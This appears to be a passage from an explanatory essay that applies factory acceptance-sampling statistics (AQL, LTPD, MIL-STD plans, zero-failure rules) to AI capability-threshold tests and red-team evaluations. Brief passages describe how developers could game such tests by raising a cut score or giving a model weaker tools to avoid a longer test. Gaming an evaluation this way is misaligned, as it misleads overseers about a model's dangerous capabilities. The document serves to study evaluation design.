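where μ is the model's true mean score, k is the cut and σ is the standard deviation of the scores from task to task. As in the pass-or-fail version, the argument of Φ is the distance between the true level and the cut, measured in standard errors. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, use the same expression for the factory capability index.

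The required number of tasks is ((z₁ + z₂) σ / (μ₂ − μ₁))², where μ₁ is the mean score to clear and μ₂ is the threshold. If these are 40% and 50%, as before, and scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 68 tasks are enough to keep both risks at 5%. The pass-or-fail version needs 265 only because its results vary more, with a standard deviation of 50 points at a 50% success rate.

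This use is safer than the lamp plan in one respect. The evaluators care about the mean itself, and an average of 68 scores is close to normally distributed even if the individual scores are not. But a mean partial score may be the wrong quantity. A model that always gets stuck halfway through an attack has a mean score of 50%, the same as a model that finishes half the attacks and fails the rest at the first step. The second model is far more dangerous because it completes attacks and the first never does. If the developer's threshold refers to completed attacks, the evaluators have to convert partial scores into a completion rate, which again requires them to assume a distribution for the scores.

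### Who should choose the points

According to NIST, producer and consumer agree on the AQL in manufacturing, but the consumer sets the LTPD. *Attribute Sampling Plans* also assigns the choice of unacceptable level to the customer. In practice, the cut-off that decides the outcome is often not derived statistically. Jiang and Yang observe that contracts or regulatory standards typically fix industrial cut-offs, and the error rates follow from them.

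An AI developer usually chooses both points itself, if it chooses them at all. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, and note that outsiders often cannot check them because the tests are internal. They worry that a company with a weaker trigger puts pressure on the others to match it. Developers face the same pressure when they choose the two risk points. A developer could loosen a strict threshold by raising the cut score without changing the threshold's wording, so nobody reading the wording would notice.

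European law leaves the question open as well. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software for diagnosing skin cancer, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that deciding what is appropriate means deciding which errors matter more, and that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across fields. They expect the technical standards now in preparation to cover procedure and leave these choices to the companies. Even using plain accuracy involves a value judgement, because it counts a missed melanoma and a healthy mole wrongly flagged as equally bad. So does setting both risks at 5%, as in the example above.

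A sensible division of these choices would follow factory practice. A regulator or other publicly accountable body would set the threshold and the largest acceptable risk of missing a model at that level. The developer would choose the level it wants cleared and its own false-alarm risk, and would pay for the tasks. The Hanford standard worked roughly this way, fixing the purchaser's protection and leaving the supplier to weigh the cost of inspection against the cost of manufacture. This arrangement also gives the developer an incentive to run a larger or better test, since that is the only way it can reduce false alarms.

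Such a body would still need a reason for putting the threshold at, say, 50% rather than 30%. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose starting from expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They use benchmark scores as indicators of how much a given system would raise these numbers. In principle, one could then find the success rate at which the added harm exceeds what society will accept, and use that as the consumer's point. They compare their estimates with limits that legislators have already set. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

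Anterola and colleagues also scale the harm by how the developer releases the model. The scaling is potentially higher for open weights than for public access through an interface, and lower for restricted access. One test could therefore need different consumer's points for different releases. A score that is tolerable for a model behind a monitored interface may be too high for one that anybody can download and modify.

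So far, the paper offers more of a method than a set of numbers. Its cyber model is anchored to existing harm of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the paper describes the remaining inputs as its own illustrative settings. For biology, it found the evidence too thin to support any quantitative threshold. For AI that automates AI research, it replaces expected harm with a criterion of whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of progress. A threshold on a trend needs a different horizontal axis from the share of tasks solved. The method also covers only where the consumer's point lies, and how often a test may miss a model at that point is a separate choice.

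### How small the risk of a missed crossing should be

The usual 10% limit comes from a setting with many lots. If a telephone company accepts one in ten bad batches of parts, the harm is minor because it can replace the parts. A missed crossing may be a single event with lasting effects, because a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. This suggests that the limit should be well below 10%, and the calculations above show that running the extra tasks is feasible.

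A developer can also set this limit by weighing the harm of an unsafe release against that of a needless delay, the same comparison that earlier set the odds for deploying a model. In Jiang and Yang's version, approving a bad process is λ times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the buyer approves a process only if the probability that it is bad is at most 1/(1 + λ). Under their approximation, which ignores earlier information, 1/(1 + λ) is also the risk of wrongly approving a process exactly at the requirement. So a 10% limit corresponds to a missed crossing being 9 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% limit to 19 times, and a 1% limit to 99 times. A developer that adopts 10% by habit in effect claims that releasing a dangerous model without the proper safeguards is only 9 times as bad as adding safeguards too early. Few people would defend that figure for a serious biological or cyber threshold.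 If there is already good reason to think the model is dangerous, the limit should be lower still.

False alarms also do harm. For a factory, Jiang and Yang list delayed launches, needless engineering investigations and lost output. A developer that wrongly declares a crossing may delay a useful model or restrict security researchers who would have used it for defence. Over time, if a rule keeps flagging models that turn out to be harmless, staff will take it less seriously and the developer will have an excuse to loosen it.

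The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on which model triggers it. In the 268-task design, models between 40% and 50% are the most likely to do so. If capability is rising quickly, a false alarm for one of these models mostly means introducing safeguards a little early. A false alarm for a model at 10% would be a real waste, but this design almost never produces one. On balance, the arguments favour a stricter limit on missed crossings than on false alarms, the reverse of the customary 5% producer's risk and 10% consumer's risk.

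If the number of tasks is fixed, the developer can reduce missed crossings only by accepting more false alarms. With 265 tasks, lowering the cut from 120 to 114 reduces missed crossings at a true success rate of 50% from 5.5% to 1.0%, but raises false alarms at a true success rate of 40% from 4.6% to 17%. With 388 tasks, the developer could keep missed crossings at 1% and false alarms at 5%.

Statisticians call the two error probabilities alpha and beta and usually make alpha smaller, but which side this protects depends on the starting assumption. In lot sampling, the starting assumption is that the lot is good, so alpha is the producer's risk. Truett points out that defence testers traditionally assume a system fails its requirement until the data show otherwise, which makes alpha the consumer's risk. If an AI evaluator starts from "this model is below the threshold" and applies the usual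 values, that sets the developer's risk at 5% and the public's at 10% or 20%. Starting from "this model has reached the threshold" swaps these values.

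## Plans indexed by acceptable quality level, and why they protect a series better than a single decision

MIL-STD-105 starts from the producer's point. The buyer names an AQL, looks up n and c, and takes whatever consumer's risk results. The Department of Defense intended these plans for a continuing series of lots and added rules that make inspection stricter when lots fail. A buyer who uses a plan on a single lot loses those rules and much of the protection.

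### From lot size to sampling plan

Suppose a buyer receives lamps in lots of 1,000 and sets the AQL at 1%. She also chooses an inspection level, which determines the sample size for a given lot size. Level II is the usual choice. Level I gives a smaller sample and level III a larger one, and four special levels give very small samples for buyers who can tolerate large risks.

One table gives a code letter for each combination of lot size and inspection level. Lots of 501 to 1,200 at level II have the letter J, which stands for a sample of 80. The master table gives the acceptance number for each code letter and AQL, which is 2 for letter J at 1%. The inspector therefore tests 80 lamps from each lot and accepts the lot if at most 2 are too dim. Level I would have led to n = 50 and c = 1, and level III to n = 125 and c = 3.

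| True percentage defective | Chance that a lot passes (n = 80, c = 2) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 4% | 37% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 6.5% | 10% |

The plan accepts 95% of lots at the AQL, as intended. But a lot with a defect rate three times the AQL still passes more often than not, and the chance of passing falls to the customary 10% only when 6.5% of the lot is defective.

Other plans for the same AQL have very different curves. The next table follows level II down the column for 1%.

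| Lot size | Sampling plan | Chance of passing at 1% defective | Chance of passing at 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | n = 13, c = 0 | 88% | 51% |
| 400 | n = 50, c = 1 | 91% | 28% |
| 1,000 | n = 80, c = 2 | 95% | 23% |
| 2,000 | n = 125, c = 3 | 96% | 12% |
| 5,000 | n = 200, c = 5 | 98% | 6% |

All five buyers could truthfully say that they inspect to an AQL of 1%, but the buyer of small lots accepts a 5% defective lot about half the time, and the buyer of large lots accepts one about 6% of the time. The Department of Defense warned in its definition of the AQL that the AQL alone does not give the chances of accepting or rejecting an individual lot, and that users had to consult the plan's OC curve for those. It defined the AQL for a continuous series of lots, as the limit of a satisfactory process average, meaning the average percentage of defective items in what the supplier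 submits.

### The switching rules

The buyer starts with the plan above, which the standard calls *normal inspection*. The next step depends on the supplier's record, which excludes inspections of resubmitted lots.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail within any five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | At least ten lots in a row pass with few defectives in total, production is steady, and the buyer wants to reduce inspection |
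| Reduced to normal | One lot fails or gives a borderline result, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to no sampling at all | Five lots fail on tightened inspection |

In the lamp example, tightened inspection keeps the sample at 80 and lowers the acceptance number from 2 to 1. Reduced inspection takes only 32 lamps. If three of them are dim, the lot fails. If two are dim, the lot passes, but the supplier goes back to normal inspection. Once the buyer stops sampling, she can resume only after the supplier has corrected the problem, and she resumes at the tightened level.

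A supplier whose lots are 3% defective has a 72% chance of triggering tightened inspection within the first five lots, compared with 2% for a supplier at 1%. Returning to normal inspection takes five accepted lots in a row. Under tightened inspection, a lot that is 3% defective passes 30% of the time, so the chance that the next five all pass is about 0.3%. A supplier exactly at the AQL has only a 35% chance of returning to normal with its next five lots, and a supplier at 0.5% defective has a 73% chance. A supplier that wants to stay off tightened inspection therefore has a reason to keep its defect rate well below the AQL.

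NIST quotes Dodge in 1942 describing a system that protects the consumer and encourages the producer to control its process, by inspecting more severely when quality is worse. It also quotes Schilling comparing a single plan to "a lone sniper" and a scheme of plans to a fusillade. ISO says the purpose of the current international edition is to use the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to hold the producer's process average at the AQL or better, while limiting the risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

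Inspectors can also tighten a plan by enlarging the sample instead of lowering the acceptance number. A US federal rule for inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, keeps the acceptance number at 2 for an AQL of 1% and doubles the sample from 84 to 168. With the larger sample, a 3% defective lot passes 12% of the time, compared with 30% under the military standard's tightened plan. The effect on good suppliers is small, since a 1% defective lot passes 76% of the time instead of 81%, but the larger sample requires twice as much inspection.

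### The curve of a whole scheme

A scheme with switching rules has its own OC curve, but a binomial sum isn't enough to calculate it, because the plan in force depends on earlier lots. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, modeled normal, reduced and tightened inspection as linked Markov chains, in which the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state. They assumed that every item has the same probability of being defective. The table compares their results for letter J and an AQL of 1% with those for the normal plan used alone.

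| True percentage defective | Lots rejected, normal plan alone | Lots rejected, whole scheme | Average sample per lot, whole scheme | Average number of lots before sampling stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38 | 664,173 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 65 | 661 |
| 1.5% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 79 | 59 |
| 2% | 21.6% | 33.1% | 80 | 25 |
| 3% | 43.2% | 60.5% | 80 | 15 |

The scheme uses evidence from earlier lots, so it is easier on suppliers at or below the AQL and harder on those above it. This makes its curve steeper, although the average sample is never larger than 80. The last column matters even more for the buyer. If she used the normal plan alone, she would accept 57% of a supplier's 3% defective lots indefinitely, whereas under the scheme she would accept about six lots out of fifteen and then stop. The exact counts for 105E would differ because Brown and Rutemiller used the stopping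 rule of the 1963 revision, which ended sampling after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection.

These are averages over a long run at constant quality, and they can mislead a buyer about a particular lot. Suppose a supplier's excellent record has earned it reduced inspection. Then a machine breaks, and the next lot is 6.5% defective. That lot would have a 10% chance of passing under normal inspection, but it has a 65% chance under reduced inspection, which samples only 32 lamps. The buyer is likely to discover the change over the next few lots, which is good enough if she can return or replace a bad lot.

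### Plans for a lot on its own

The switching rules don't help a buyer who receives only one lot. For this case, the Department of Defense told users to choose a *limiting quality* (the LTPD) and a consumer's risk to go with it, then use only the plans for their AQL that gave at least that much protection.

Suppose the buyer of 1,000 lamps wants at most a 10% chance of accepting an isolated lot that is 5% defective. The letter J plan would accept such a lot 23% of the time and the letter K plan 12%, so she needs the letter L plan, which samples 200 lamps and has an acceptance number of 5. If she can test only 80, she can lower the acceptance number to 1, which gives a 9% chance of accepting the 5% defective lot but rejects 19% of lots at the AQL.

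ISO (2020) has a separate standard for unique lots, isolated lots and short series, which uses limiting quality as the index instead of the AQL. According to ISO, the consumer's risk at the limiting quality is usually below 10%. The buyer chooses the quality she can't accept, and the tables give her a plan under which a lot that bad is unlikely to pass. She then has to check how often a good lot would pass.

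ISO's 1985 edition, now withdrawn, provided one procedure for lots that both the supplier and the consumer regarded as isolated, and another for lots that the supplier saw as part of a continuing series but the consumer did not. The first applied unless someone gave instructions to use the second.

### Should anyone sample at all?

Some statisticians have argued that acceptance sampling is often pointless, for a series or for a single lot. Alexander Mood made the mathematical case in 1943. Suppose a stable process makes each lamp defective with probability 3%, independently of the others. If an inspector tests 80 lamps from a lot of 1,000, the expected share of defective lamps among the other 920 is 3%, whether she finds no defective lamps or ten. The plan above would reject 43% of lots from this process, and the uninspected lamps in the rejected lots would be no worse on average than those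 in the accepted ones.

Let N be the lot size, D the number of defectives in the whole lot, and p the average defect rate. Then

Cov(defectives in sample, defectives in the rest) = [n(N − n) / (N(N − 1))] · [Var(D) − N p(1 − p)].

For a stable process, D is binomial with variance N p(1 − p), so the second bracket is zero and the sample carries no information about the rest.

W. Edwards Deming turned this into a cost rule in the 1980s. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting one defective item through. Leaving an item uninspected costs p · k₂ on average, so the buyer should inspect nothing if p is below k₁/k₂ and everything if it is above. When p is known, inspecting only part of the lot never costs less, because the same comparison applies to every item.

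An example in Brown and Rutemiller unintentionally illustrates this. For a process that is 4% defective, sampling costs $1.36 per manufactured item and inspecting everything costs $1.60, so they credited sampling with saving about 23 cents per item. But each defective that gets through costs $30, so inspecting nothing would have cost 4% of $30, or $1.20 per item, less than either.

The argument depends on knowing p. Suppose instead that a supplier's machine is sometimes in good order and sometimes not, so that half the lots are 1% defective and half are 5%. The average is still 3%, but the sample now helps show which kind of lot the inspector has. Under the plan with n = 80 and c = 2, the rest of an accepted lot is on average 1.8% defective, and the rest of a rejected lot is on average 4.8%.

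If inspecting a lamp costs $1 and a missed defective costs $40, Deming's break-even point is 2.5% defective. The average costs below are for lots of 1,000, where the inspector checks every lamp in any lot that fails the sample.

| Policy | Every lot 3% defective | Half the lots 1%, half 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Inspect everything | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Sample 80, then decide | $1,105 | $843 |

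Sampling wastes money in the middle column but is the best policy in the right-hand one. This is because the covariance formula reduces to n(N − n)V when the defect rate varies between lots with variance V, so the sample is informative exactly to the extent that the rate is uncertain.

The designers of sampling plans mostly had that uncertainty in mind. Brown and Rutemiller wrote that sampling is meant to guard against sudden increases in p when a process goes out of control. Hald (1978) likewise explained in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the classical plans include limits such as the LTPD to protect against outliers. Mood and Deming's objection is correct when the buyer knows the process average and can trust the process to stay stable, but it doesn't apply when she is trying to find out the average.

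Some manufacturers follow an all-or-none policy. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), they accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect every unit from new or doubtful suppliers until things improve. Baudin adds that the quality needed to skip inspection takes mature processes, so it can't be expected of new products or in high-technology industries, where a product is obsolete by the time its process has matured.

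### One model or a run of models

Evaluators test a new AI model because they do not know its average success rate, so V is large and each task they run gives information about the tasks they do not run. Mood and Deming's objection therefore does not apply to a first test of a new model.

It does apply when the developer already knows the rate. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model has solved 40% of 1,000 independent tasks, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Running the 67-task test from the previous section would flag this model about half the time, almost entirely by chance, so the developer should rely on the 1,000 results instead. Nobody can run every task, but a developer that is already fairly sure its model has crossed the threshold can follow an equivalent of the all-or-none policy by adding the safeguards without waiting for a test.

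A decision about one model is like a decision about an isolated lot, so the appropriate plan starts from the capability threshold and a stated risk of missing a model at that level. It would not be enough for a developer to say that its rule rarely flags harmless models, just as the lamp buyers learned little from an AQL of 1% about lots that were 5% defective.

The two sides may also disagree about whether a test belongs to a series or stands alone, as ISO allowed for in 1985. A developer that releases a model every few months may see each test as one of a series, in which a later test can correct an earlier mistake. For a regulator or the public, releasing a dangerous model may do harm that no later test can undo. ISO's default of treating the lot as isolated seems right here too.

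A series of releases, or of *checkpoints* (versions the developer saves during training), has a history that would be wasteful to ignore. The military rules are too slow for this. When lots are 3% defective, sampling stops only after about 15 lots, and few developers release 15 major models in a year. The rules also use only the verdicts, even though a score just below the cut is also a warning.

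A developer could therefore use a stricter test after a near-miss. Suppose it uses the 67-task test with a cut of 27 and treats any score from 20 to 26 as a near-miss. After a near-miss, the next version gets the 265-task test with a cut of 114, which misses a model at the 50% threshold only 1% of the time. Suppose also that one version is truly at 40% and the next at 50%, that the tests use fresh tasks, and that once a version has crossed, the safeguards stay in place for later ones. If both versions take the short test, the chance that both pass is about 2%. With the near-miss rule, it is about 0.6%, because a version at 40% almost always scores at least 20. A version at 20% would trigger the longer test only about 4% of the time, so the developer would run the extra tasks mainly when a model was getting close. The container rule also tightens by adding tasks, which keeps false alarms down.

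Reduced inspection, by contrast, should not carry over to capability tests. A factory can use a smaller sample after good results because a process that has run well for ten lots will probably run well for the eleventh. Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, so ten clean results on weaker models are poor evidence about the next one. The lamp buyer's 65% chance of accepting a bad lot after a good run would be a serious risk in a capability test. ISO lists common reasons why factories do not use switching rules, including intermittent production and goods from several sources, and adds that not all of them may be valid. These two reasons apply to some extent to AI models, which appear months apart and often come from different training methods. They are good reasons not to relax a test because of past results, but they are not good reasons to avoid tightening it.

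A lamp factory escapes tightened inspection by making better lamps, but an AI developer could escape a longer test by getting a lower score, and the easiest way to do that is to give the model weaker tools or less time. A near-miss rule therefore needs someone other than the developer to decide the test set-up, or at least to check that it does not change between versions.

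## Plans that allow no failures, and rare events

A *zero-acceptance plan* sets the acceptance number to zero, the smallest possible value. A buyer using one accepts a lot only if the sample contains no defectives, and an AI evaluator using one declares the threshold crossed as soon as the model solves one task. These plans need fewer items than any other single-sample plan with the same LTPD and consumer's risk, but they reject many good lots.

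### The curve and its price

With c = 0, the binomial sum has only one term. Each item is good with probability 1 − p, and the lot passes only if all n are good, so

L(p) = (1 − p)^n.

To keep the consumer's risk at or below β for a lot with a fraction p₂ defective, the inspector needs (1 − p₂)^n ≤ β, which gives

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p₂).

A plan that allows no failures needs at least ln(β)/ln(1 − p₂) trials to keep the risk of accepting a lot with defective rate p₂ at or below β. For a 10% defective lot and a 10% risk, this is 2.303/0.1054, or 21.9, so 22 trials are enough. For a 1% defective lot and a 5% risk, it is 298.1, so the inspector needs 299. When p₂ is small, ln(1 − p₂) is close to −p₂, so the sample size is roughly 3/p₂ for a 5% risk and 2.3/p₂ for a 10% risk.

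The inspector can calculate n with the formula, instead of searching for it as in earlier plans, only because the inspector no longer specifies both risk points. Because the plan allows no failures, once n is large enough to protect the consumer, the inspector has nothing left to adjust to limit the producer's risk.

*LTPD*, a reference page for semiconductor engineers, lists plans that all have a limit of 10% defective and a consumer's risk of about 10%. The sample size is 22 with no defectives allowed, 38 with one, and 52 with two. The table below shows how often lots pass each plan.

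| True percentage defective | n = 22, c = 0 | n = 38, c = 1 | n = 52, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 89.6% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| 2% | 64.1% | 82.4% | 91.4% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 42.7% | 51.5% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

The three plans protect the buyer almost equally at 10% defective. At 1%, the plan that allows no defectives rejects about 20% of lots, while the plan that allows one rejects about 5%. Testing 16 more items under the second plan cuts rejections of these fairly good lots by nearly three quarters.

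The difference comes from the shape of the curves near zero. The slope of (1 − p)^n at p = 0 is −n, so the chance of passing starts to fall as soon as the defect rate rises above zero. If the plan allows one defective, the curve is flat at zero, because a lot fails only if the sample contains at least two defectives. To pass the 22-item plan 95% of the time, a supplier must keep its defect rate at about 0.23%, which is 43 times lower than the rate the plan is designed to catch. With 38 items and one defective allowed, a rate of about 0.94% is enough.

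A larger zero-acceptance sample does not help with this, because it lowers both levels together. With n = 231, the LTPD falls to 1% and the supplier has to achieve a defect rate of about 0.022%. Levinson, in the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, therefore calls zero-acceptance plans viable when the supplier is extremely confident in its quality.

### Why the Pentagon chose zero

The Pentagon's 1987 order to accept lots only if the sample contained no defectives lacked guidance, which the Department of Defense supplied in a new standard, *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996). The Pentagon moved to zero mainly because of the message the old plans had sent to suppliers. In *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* (1999), two Army quality specialists, Liuzza and Pap, explained that the Pentagon's contracts had always required every item to conform, but its sampling plans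 withdrew that requirement by allowing defectives in the sample. They wrote that both sides had become adept at explaining failed lots as statistical accidents that the government should buy anyway. They also pointed out that a small variation in a $5 part could make a $5 million system fail.

The Pentagon wanted suppliers to control production well enough to achieve defect rates of 1 to 100 per million, depending on the importance of the characteristic. MIL-STD-1916 lets a supplier offer evidence of good process control in place of sampling. Richter and Lorber, describing the draft standard, wrote that its "fairly high sampling producer's risks" were meant to work together with this option. A supplier with good controls could avoid the harsh sampling plans, and one with mediocre quality would face more screening and paperwork.

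According to Liuzza and Pap, when a sample fails, the government withholds acceptance, the contractor has to take corrective steps, and the two sides then negotiate whether to reject, screen or rework the lot. If defects lead to long periods of screening, *MIL-STD-1916* lets the government stop accepting the product until the contractor removes their cause, and sampling then restarts at the tightened level. The standard is still in use, and ASTM published a civilian version, the *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product*, in 2024.

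### The critics

SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* calls these plans "quite controversial". It says they separate good lots from bad ones less well than plans that allow some defectives, and protect the consumer no better at the same LTPD. It also suggests that car makers and drug companies like them for a legal reason, because the company never has a record of accepting a lot after finding a defect in the sample.

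Chirico (2018), in *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling*, criticised the aerospace industry's new zero-acceptance standard, AS9138. He found that the old military plans gave lower consumer's risks at their own LTPDs than most plans in the new standard. A follow-up article in Quality Digest, *Using MIL-STD-105 As A Process Control Procedure*, acknowledges the "undeniable emotional appeal" of zero but warns readers not to assume that it gives better protection.

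Liuzza and Pap concede that the plans discriminate less, but reply that the Pentagon was "only secondarily interested" in the OC curve. They reason correctly that a defective item in a small sample shows that the lot is probably not in the parts-per-million range, since a lot with 100 defectives per million has only a 0.8% chance of producing any in a sample of 80. But a clean sample doesn't show that the lot is in that range, because a lot that is 1% defective, a hundred times worse, still has a 45% chance of giving a clean sample of 80. Liuzza and Pap accept this, and say that the contractor gets the benefit of the doubt when a sample is clean. To show by sampling that a lot has at most 100 defectives per million, with a 10% risk of error, an inspector would need a clean sample of 23,025 items.

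The critics are right about the statistics, but they judge the plans as tests, and the Pentagon meant them partly to put pressure on suppliers. Whether that pressure is worth its cost depends on the product. In *Comparing the cost of quality between C = 0 acceptance plans*, Gershon and Christobek (2005) compared these plans with the older military ones, counting the costs to both producer and consumer, and identified six factors that affect the total.

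Dodge had proposed a different remedy in 1955, called *chain sampling*, which counts the defectives in the last few lots together. Hopkins, Nutt and Heathcock (1972) reported that the US Army Missile Command used it for test firings, where every trial destroys a missile. In one of their examples, the inspector tests 10 items per lot, allows at most one defective over three consecutive lots, and restarts the count after any rejection. By their formula, a lot that is 1% defective passes 98% of the time, compared with 90% if the inspector allowed no defectives. A lot that is 10% defective also passes more often, 60% of the time compared with 35%. Hopkins and colleagues restrict the method to steady production in which each lot should be about as good as the last, so it does not suit a series of AI models that grow more capable.

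### When one success means "crossed"

Some thresholds concern whether an AI model can do something at all, such as produce one working attack on a well-defended network. One verified success shows that the model has crossed such a threshold, so false alarms can come only from faulty grading. Failures are much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has an 80% chance of failing 220 times in a row.

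If the threshold is a rate, the zero-acceptance plan, which declares a crossing after one success, has the faults described above. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and the evaluators run 22 tasks. They miss a model at the threshold 10% of the time and flag a model with a 1% success rate about 20% of the time. If they expand the test to 100 tasks and keep the same rule, they flag the 1% model 63% of the time.

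Under MIL-STD-1916, a single failure is a reason to withhold the verdict and investigate. A developer could do the same after a model solves one task, by checking whether the success was genuine and what it required. The standard's sampling plans are less suitable for capability tests. ASTM warns that they are not intended for cases where screening is not feasible, and nobody can screen the tasks that users will give a model after its release.

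### How many clean trials a rare event needs

Some harms matter even when they are very rare. A model that gives dangerous help once in 10,000 requests would do so about 100 times in a million. Developers often test for such behaviour by *red teaming*, in which testers try to draw out harmful answers, and report finding none.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much evidence a result with no failures provides. Its author, Bandana Kaur, works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company that might gain from her argument that skilled probing is more valuable than large sets of fixed prompts. But any reader can check the main formula, (1 − p)^n, by hand.

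Kaur defines *false certification* as a clean result from a model whose true rate of harmful answers is p. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to keep the probability of false certification below 5%.

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 |

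When the rate falls tenfold, the number of trials needed rises about tenfold. The formula also gives the highest plausible rate after a test with no failures. With no harmful answers in 520 trials, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. This limit is approximately 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper on clinical trials by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

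### The boundary

Kaur also derives a rate below which no test of practical size can tell evaluators much. Her calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at a rate p, and that it does so at half that rate. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

She asks for a result that at least halves the odds and assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 trials. The boundary is then approximately

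p = ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 72,000. At that rate, a model has a 25% chance of giving 100,000 clean answers, and a model at half the rate has a 50% chance, so a clean result halves the odds. At lower rates, both models usually give clean results, and the evaluators learn little about which one they have. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their tests and rely on other evidence.

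Kaur's argument is sound, but the number depends on her choices. The boundary is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a developer that can run a million short prompts can move it to 1 in 720,000. For long hacking tasks, only 500 attempts might be possible, putting the boundary at about 0.28%. For a clean result to cut the odds by a factor of ten, evaluators would need about 3.3 times as many trials. Kaur does not claim that any particular biological or chemical risk lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough to know.

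Above the boundary, a clean result can be strong evidence, and Kaur criticises people who dismiss safety tests altogether. At 1% against 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. Kaur notes that a clean run outweighs a single harmful answer, but here both results favour the lower rate. A model at 1% would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one divides the odds of the higher rate by about 7. Under a rule that allows no failures, that one answer would still count as crossing the threshold.

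The OC curve shows how often a plan that allows no failures rejects the better model. With 520 prompts and no harmful answers allowed, a model with a 1% harmful-answer rate has a 0.5% chance of passing, but a model with a 0.5% rate has only a 7% chance. Allowing one harmful answer raises those chances to 3.4% and 27%. The same 520 prompts do little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a run with no harmful answers divides the odds of the higher rate by only 1.3, and a run with exactly one multiplies them by about 1.5.

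### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published sets of test prompts, ranging from 250 prompts in XSTest to 2,100 in a subset of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed at a 1% failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass with no failures, and so be falsely certified, 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. On the SafetyBench subset, it would pass 12.2% of the time.

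Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than putting an upper bound on the rate of one. Kaur simulated tests meant to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detecting it ranged from 14.9% with XSTest to 59.3% with SafetyBench, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The audit provides little information about the quality of the suites because it uses only the number of prompts in each. The harm rates are Kaur's assumptions, and she acknowledges that the suites measure different things. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test whether a model refuses too often. A clean result on XSTest would not be evidence about whether a model gives dangerous help, even with ten times as many prompts.

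### Near-independent trials

Using (1 − p)^n as the probability of no failures in n trials assumes that the trials are independent. But prompt collections often contain many rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Suppose that 299 prompts consist of 13 requests, each in 23 wordings, and that the model's answer depends only on the request. The evaluators then have 13 independent trials. If the model would comply with 1% of such requests, the chance that it complies with none of the 13 is 0.99^13, or 88%. With 299 independent trials, the chance of seeing no compliance would be 5%.

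Results on rewordings of the same prompt are usually only partly correlated. To account for this, survey statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence itself to calculate the final error rates.

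Repeating a prompt causes a similar problem. In Kaur's example, the AI developer Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt (1,640 in all). The estimated rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The published numbers do not give the rate per response. It is not 4 out of 1,640, or 0.24%, because the 4 counts prompts, and about half the responses to one of those prompts were bad.

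### When the testers adapt

Skilled testers read each answer and use it to choose the next prompt, so their prompts are not a random sample. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts this way has run one trial, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. To get a second trial, the evaluators have to start again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. A developer that puts n = 100 into the formula would claim far more certainty than it has.

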